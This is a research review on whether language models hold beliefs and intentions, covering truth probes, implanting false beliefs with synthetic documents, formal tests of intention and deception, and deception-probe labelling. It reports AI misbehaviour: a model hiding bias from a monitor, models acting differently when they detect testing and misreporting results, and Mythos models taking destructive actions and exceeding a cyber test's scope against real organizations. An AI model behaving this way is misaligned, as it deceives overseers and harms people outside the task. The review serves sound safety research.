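*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the directions for correctness on different tasks are nearly perpendicular, and takes this to explain why probes fail to transfer. But nearly perpendicular probes can still agree. For example, probes with weights (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) have a cosine of 1/101, yet they rank every input identically if only the first number in the activation vectors varies. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by how much the activations vary along each direction. Their measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes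 transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

Even a general truth direction may not represent truth itself. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode linearly as agreement with most of the examples in their training data. By that standard, a popular myth would count as true. Detectors that do well on prompted lies also may not do well on other lies. *Did you lie?* tested detectors on 13 reasoning models that researchers had trained to lie. All the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

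The evidence for a single belief-like state is mixed by Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. Truth directions in the middle layers are accurate and fairly coherent for simple facts. But uniformity depends heavily on the training data, and the evidence that the network uses the most uniform directions is weak.

### Implanting a belief

Researchers rarely know in advance what a model believes, which makes it hard to check a test of belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, approached this by trying to give models false beliefs and measuring how deep they went. They used 24 false claims that ranged from plausible news to a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of the distance. They tried to implant each claim in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

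- **Prompting.** They wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the best one.
- **Editing.** They changed the weights that link a subject to a fact, such as cakes to 350 °F.
- **Synthetic documents.** They trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks that depended on a false claim without mentioning it. A model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450 °F had to write software for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents usually led the models to apply the false claims, except for the most absurd ones, but editing did not.

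Slocum and colleagues tested the robustness of the models' beliefs in two ways. They told the models that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while most models trained on documents kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Letting a trained model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) before answering didn't consistently weaken its belief. Beliefs in the least plausible claims were less stable. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

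The internal test used ordinary truth probes trained on 200 general-knowledge questions. After prompting or document training, the probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. So a probe can classify a prompted claim as true even though the model will give it up under pressure. The probe may be detecting that the model represents p as true according to the prompt, which is closer to representing that a speaker holds p than to believing p.

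In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that could expose the implanted claims. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 claims that they had not implanted. They trained probes to distinguish true from false on 59 claims at a time and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false claims but missed all the invented events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five from before. For the missed events, the researchers found no linear difference between an implanted falsehood and real knowledge.

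A detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves a claim. The invented documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected those words. The behavioral results also depend on another model, which judged the answers and excluded the ambiguous ones.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two successful methods by training a model to accept whatever facts appeared in a tagged part of its prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model gave in to pushback more than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact did.

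### Belief as a pattern in behavior

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network partly because the language models they described in 2024 showed little behavior besides text. Interpretationists such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett, like Smith and colleagues, treat a belief as a pattern in behavior. Interpretationists don't think belief requires an inner tag. In their view, we detect a belief by assuming that the system is rational and seeing how well the belief predicts what the system does.

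Smolin and Wilder (2026) devised a way to measure this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked the models 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others about what to decide, such as whether to accept a bet. They tested whether a single number z between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers.

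The relation between z and the answers has to be simple. If any function were allowed, one number could encode arbitrary behavior, which is the same problem that unrestricted maps create for causal abstraction. Smolin and Wilder therefore assumed that the chance of a "yes" decision rises with z according to

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), and α and β are constants for each question. Consider a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. Its expected value is 2z − (1 − z), so a rational player should accept when z is above 1/3. With β = 3 and α = 2.08, the formula puts the 50% mark exactly there. A model with z = 0.2 would accept the bet 11% of the time, and one with z = 0.6 would accept it 96% of the time.

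For the most capable models, a value of z inferred from some answers predicted the others well. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were less predictable and often required a higher z for a bet than for an equivalent decision worded differently. In the best models, asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together.

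This is good evidence that the concept of belief helps predict how these models make decisions of this kind. It does not locate anything a probe could read, and a probe's failure to transfer would not count against it. Interpretationism also has difficulty with a model that behaves as if it believes p in every test but represents p as false. Slocum and colleagues included internal tests for this reason. An interpretationist can reply that such a model must behave differently in some situation, but that situation may be the one that worries a developer most.

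It is also unclear what holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then asked for probabilities. About half the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning the model had just written, so two conversations with the same model can involve different beliefs. Smith and colleagues regard this dependence on context as a major obstacle to attributing beliefs, partly because a model may treat a description of a situation as an invitation to play a role.

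Chalmers's propositional interpretability draws on both behavior and internal mechanisms. Its aim is "thought logging," Chalmers's term for keeping a running record of a system's propositional attitudes. A truth probe can contribute only a little to this log, because someone has to supply each sentence it classifies. The log would also have to record which propositions the system is considering and its attitude to each.

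### Skeptics about machine belief

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argues that a bare language model doesn't really know or believe anything. It has learned which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A model can also learn that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", although there is no fact to know. Shanahan adds that a model doesn't inhabit the world that human speakers share, so it can't fully take part in their practice of calling things true or false.

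Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument from word prediction confuses a system's goal with the means it uses. Evolution selected humans for reproduction rather than for true beliefs, but true beliefs often helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

Other skeptics say that models rely on memorization and shallow shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein reject this as a general explanation. If models relied on shortcuts, we would expect inconsistent answers, but *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, found that larger models' stated beliefs passed consistency checks more often. Consistency alone can't settle the matter, because the probes that followed Alice were also consistent.

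The implanted claims are harder to explain as shortcuts. Learning only to put "450 °F" after "bake the cake at" would not explain why a model also changes its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. A skeptic could still describe that estimate as a likely continuation of the text, because everything a language model writes is one. The results also don't answer Shanahan's objection about sharing a world with human speakers, because Slocum and colleagues tested the models only through text.

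## When a representation counts as an intention

A coding assistant that believes its code contains a bug may report the bug or hide it from the reviewer, depending partly on what the assistant is trying to achieve.

### Intentions, beliefs and predictions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if both include butter and the man bought margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote. A belief, like the detective's list, should match the world, whereas an intention should make the world match it.

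The difference between an intention and a prediction matters for language models because developers first train them to predict text. Suppose a probe finds a state that is active whenever a model is about to write something misleading. The state might be an intention to mislead or a prediction of the next few words, and either would fit the output equally well. An experimenter could try to separate the two by replacing the misleading sentence with an honest one. If the state is an intention, the model should then find another way to mislead, whereas a prediction would only need to change to fit the new text.

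Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans. Someone who intends to be in Boston tomorrow works out how to get there, takes the train if the airline cancels the flight, and doesn't keep reconsidering whether to go. Merely expecting to be there has no such effects. An assistant that intended a reviewer to miss a bug might write a vague summary, then look for another way to hide it if the reviewer asked to see the tests.

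### What a "deception" direction might track

A direction that is active during deceptive text could track the topic of deception, a lie by someone in the text or the model's own aim:

| What the model is doing | Topic | Someone's lie | Model's own aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug openly | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Explaining how con artists work | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Writing a villain's lie for a novel | Active | Active | Inactive |
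| Lying to a reviewer to hide a bug | Active | Active | Active |

If researchers compare only the first and last rows, all three directions will get a perfect score. They need the middle rows to tell the directions apart, but the model itself may not keep them separate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section headed "Internal conflation of roleplay with deception".

### Would the agent still act if the outcome were guaranteed?

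*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention by an agent's reasons for acting. Informally, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He would still start the fire if something else were going to destroy the car, so destroying it is a side effect that he foresees but doesn't intend.

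For the formal version, let π be the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), π̂ an alternative policy and U the agent's utility, a number for how good the result is for the agent. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if, for some alternative π̂,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have caused it]

E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. Y must also be minimal, meaning the inequality fails for every smaller set of outcomes.

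Suppose the coding assistant can write a plain summary or a vague one. Approval is worth 10 to it, and a vague summary costs 1 in extra effort. If the summary is plain, the reviewer finds the bug and rejects the code, for a utility of 0. If it is vague, the reviewer misses the bug and approves the code, for a utility of 10 − 1 = 9. The reviewer also finishes early, which is worth nothing to the assistant. To test each outcome, we guarantee it and see whether the plain summary becomes worth at least 9:

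| Guaranteed outcome | Utility of plain summary | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| The reviewer approves the code | 10 | Yes |
| The reviewer misses the bug | 10 | Yes |
| The reviewer finishes early | 0 | No |

The assistant intends the reviewer to miss the bug because that is a means to approval. Ward and colleagues wanted their definition to cover means as well as ends. By their definition, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and to stop anyone from switching it off before it delivers the coffee.

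Suppose a second assistant gets 5 for leaving out technical details and nothing for approval, so the vague summary is worth 5 to it and the plain one is worth 0. If the reviewer were guaranteed to miss the bug, the plain summary would still be worth 0, so this assistant does not intend the reviewer to miss it. It writes the same summary as the first assistant and misleads the reviewer just as much.

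The definition uses sets of outcomes because an agent may have several reasons for acting, and no single reason may be enough. To put numbers on one of Ward and colleagues' examples, suppose Alice gives to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her taxes. If each benefit is worth 4 and the gift costs 5, giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If one benefit were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 4, so she would still give. If two were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 8, so she wouldn't. Each benefit belongs to a pair that passes the test, so Alice intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because it is worth nothing to her and no pair needs it to pass.

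The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends an outcome. If the reviewer approves everything on Fridays without reading it, the assistant's summary makes no difference to approval that day, so the assistant doesn't intend that approval.

Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on the agent's own model of what causes what. Ward and colleagues use a well-known example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle.

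### From intention to deception

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) defines deception in terms of both what an agent intends and what it believes. Roughly, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that it does not believe itself. The belief condition excludes honest mistakes. For example, an assistant that wrongly believes its code has no bugs, and intentionally convinces a reviewer of this, causes a false belief but does not deceive the reviewer.

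The intention must be about the other agent's belief, which is harder to establish than an intention to get some reward. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it stops whining once the door is open, that is evidence that it intended to get outside, but not that it intended to fool its owner. Smith and colleagues propose watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly skeptical. If it keeps whining, that suggests a learned habit.

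An assistant might have learned that vague summaries win approval but not represent what reviewers believe, so it would intend to win approval but not to create a false belief. To test for this, one could tell the assistant that the reviewer already knows about the bug its summary obscures. An assistant that relied on the reviewer's ignorance would no longer have a reason to be vague, while one that was vague out of habit would probably stay vague.

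### Inferring intention from behavior

Nobody can directly observe a language model's utilities or world model, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioral version of their test. In this version, a system intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes what the system does. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that makes the best choice in every altered situation and changes its policy only when doing so strictly increases its utility.

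The test has been applied to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. Agents that had trained with coins in many places changed course, which is evidence that they intended to get the coin.

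Ward and colleagues also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user mentioned a banana first, GPT-4 agreed that it was a great choice and stopped hinting. If the user suggested an apple, GPT-4 kept hinting at a banana. By the behavioral test, it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

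The test can go wrong, as another trial shows. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user's knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it. Or it may have understood them all along, and the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence changed more than whether the user would know how to make C-4, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of that knowledge.

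The test is also very easy to pass. A thermostat turns the heating off if sunshine warms the room, so by the behavioral definition it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers a very broad range of systems and say that it is better suited to systems that behave more like rational agents.

They do not apply the test to activations, but it suggests what an internal state would have to do to count as the assistant's aim. Changing the state from "the reviewer misses the bug" to "the reviewer finds the bug" should change the summary, the choice of tests and the answers to the reviewer's questions, all in ways that help the reviewer. If the change affected only the tone of the summary, the state would count as a style rather than an aim. If approval were guaranteed, the model should stop hiding the bug while still representing it.

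### The trouble with labels for deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues proposed using probes to catch a model's deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Training and testing such a probe requires examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and colleagues argue that such examples do not yet exist for strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

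In one scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which receives a tip that company policy forbids it to trade on. If Alpha makes the trade, its manager asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie. Smith and colleagues ask who would be deceived. Alpha misleads its manager within the story, but the model may take the whole prompt as an instruction to play a dishonest bot, in which case it isn't trying to mislead the real user. A probe that detected these lies might be detecting a character's lie rather than the model's own.

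Smith and colleagues found signs of playacting in the MASK honesty benchmark. In one scenario, a secret agent guards classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. Most of the models they asked found most MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess the job of a prompt's writer, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher for MASK prompts but rarely for real ones. Asking these questions may itself make a model suspicious, so the answers don't prove that the model was thinking of the scenario as fiction when it first responded.

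A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, although it dropped the MASK characters almost every time someone told it to stop roleplaying. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same lasting effect, so Smith and colleagues think the original prompt changed its belief about its identity. If they are right, "I am Qwen" is a mistake, and labeling it as a lie would give a probe incorrect training data.

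Other apparent deception may be a reflex. Researchers trained one model to summarize loan applications, rewarding it for favoring applicants of certain nationalities and penalizing it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got the bias past the monitor. Because the training was so narrow, Smith and colleagues guess that the model simply learned to write more critically about some nationalities, though it might have planned this to hide its reasons.

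Beliefs and goals are harder to infer in language models than in animals. A creature's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so if we know two of these, we can often work out the third. We have a good idea of what animals want, such as food and safety, so their actions are evidence of what they believe. We are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. In a conversation, the model's only actions are its statements, so we can't compare what it says with what it does, as we could with a person.

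### Benchmarks for lying and other ways round the problem

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) avoids the question of intention by testing for lies, which it defines as statements the model believes to be false. The benchmark varies both what the lie is about and the reason for lying. Testing for lies instead of intention makes examples easier to collect, but the labels still depend on the model's beliefs. A lie detector would also miss the vague summary if every sentence in it were true.

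An early version of one of the benchmark's datasets asked the model a biology question, told it that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and required it to reply with a single letter. When Smith and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 27B, the model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter alone looks like a deliberate lie to prevent harm, but a model that wanted to deceive the user would probably not announce it. Gemma may have been refusing while still following the instruction to give one letter, though it may also have tried to deceive the user and been unable to suppress its usual disclaimer. The dataset now uses a less heavy-handed prompt.

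Labels can also come from a model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it plans to mislead someone, the label is usually clear. But a probe trained on these examples may learn to detect written scheming rather than the intention to deceive. The method also labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan. Smith and colleagues think the method is sound for current models, which can do little complex planning without writing it down, but doubt it will work for future ones.

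Probes trained on simple lies might still generalize to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody can check it without clear examples of strategic deception. *Did you lie?* found that accuracy dropped from prompted to trained lying, which gives some reason to doubt that the probes would generalize.

Even with perfect labels, a probe for deception might not work, because the model's deceptions must have something in common internally. Human interrogators can look for signs of nervousness, since lying often makes people nervous. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is an enormous table of stored replies. Some of its replies might look deceptive to us, but nothing inside the table would distinguish them from the rest. Real language models are not like this, but they might still use different mechanisms for different kinds of deception. Smith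 and colleagues expect this of reflexes in particular.

### What Anthropic concludes about awareness of testing

Anthropic's system cards include evidence from inside its models about whether they recognize that they are being tested. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. This claim is about what can be decoded from the representations. The card separately reports that awareness of testing has so far had only modest effects on behavior, which is a claim about how the model uses that information.

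*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a test reported in the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

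This mapping is supposed to show that the model uses the internal state, because the score depends on a link between that state and an action. But a judge's opinion that the two are linked is weaker evidence than a measured change in behavior. As cheema objects, the card contains little or nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Anthropic inhibited Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, then ran behavioral audits and tests of deception and sycophancy. It also inhibited such representations in Claude Mythos Preview. If a model behaves worse under this inhibition than under an equally strong random change to its activations, its good behavior probably depended partly on recognizing the test.

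Researchers without access to activations can change the prompt instead. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable models a task that invited cheating, with or without a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two 5.2 models as the same underlying model, so this result is relevant to the 43% figure too.

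This result shows that information about testing can substantially change the model's behavior, at least in one environment, though peralice calls the work very tentative. The result doesn't reveal the model's aim. Fable 5.2 may cheat less to look honest to its testers, or because it reads the line as a hint that cheating would defeat the purpose of the task. On other tasks, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had reported numbers that differed from those in its own code. In those cases the model's actions contradict its statements, as Smith and colleagues hoped might happen in agents that write software. To apply the guaranteed-outcome test, one could tell the model that its solution had already passed and see whether it still misreported the numbers.

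### What Anthropic concludes about aims

According to *Section 4a*, a summary of that part of the Mythos Preview system card, the model's internal representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation were regularly active while it did things it shouldn't, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time.

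Both conclusions rest on matching labeled internal states with actions that occur at the same moment. If the labels are right, the match is evidence that the model represented the action as forbidden, but not that it aimed to break the rule. Similarly, Bob knew that the fire would destroy Alice's car, but that does not show that he aimed to destroy it. To show that Mythos 5 intended to break a rule, researchers would have to show that breaking it was part of the model's reason for acting. Anthropic's description suggests that the model was usually trying to achieve the user's goal.

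Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview has no coherent misaligned goals after searching for them and finding none. The reliability of that result depends on the search methods, and if Smith and colleagues are right, nobody has been able to test a deception detector on clear cases of strategic deception. Anthropic's conclusion must therefore be based largely on how the model behaved.

Behavior also led Anthropic to raise its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cited uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that "low" was still right for the 5.2 models.

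The UK AI Security Institute had disclosed an incident of this kind in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left its internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model exceeded the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

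Whether Mythos 5 intended those effects depends partly on what it believed. If it mistook real computers for part of the simulation, it was in Louis's position and did not intend to harm real organizations. A well-tested probe for whether the model represented its targets as real would give evidence about that belief. To test intention as well, one could repeat the runs in a sealed copy of the environment and give the model the protected data at the start. If it then left the other computers alone, it had probably attacked them in the original runs as a means of getting the data.
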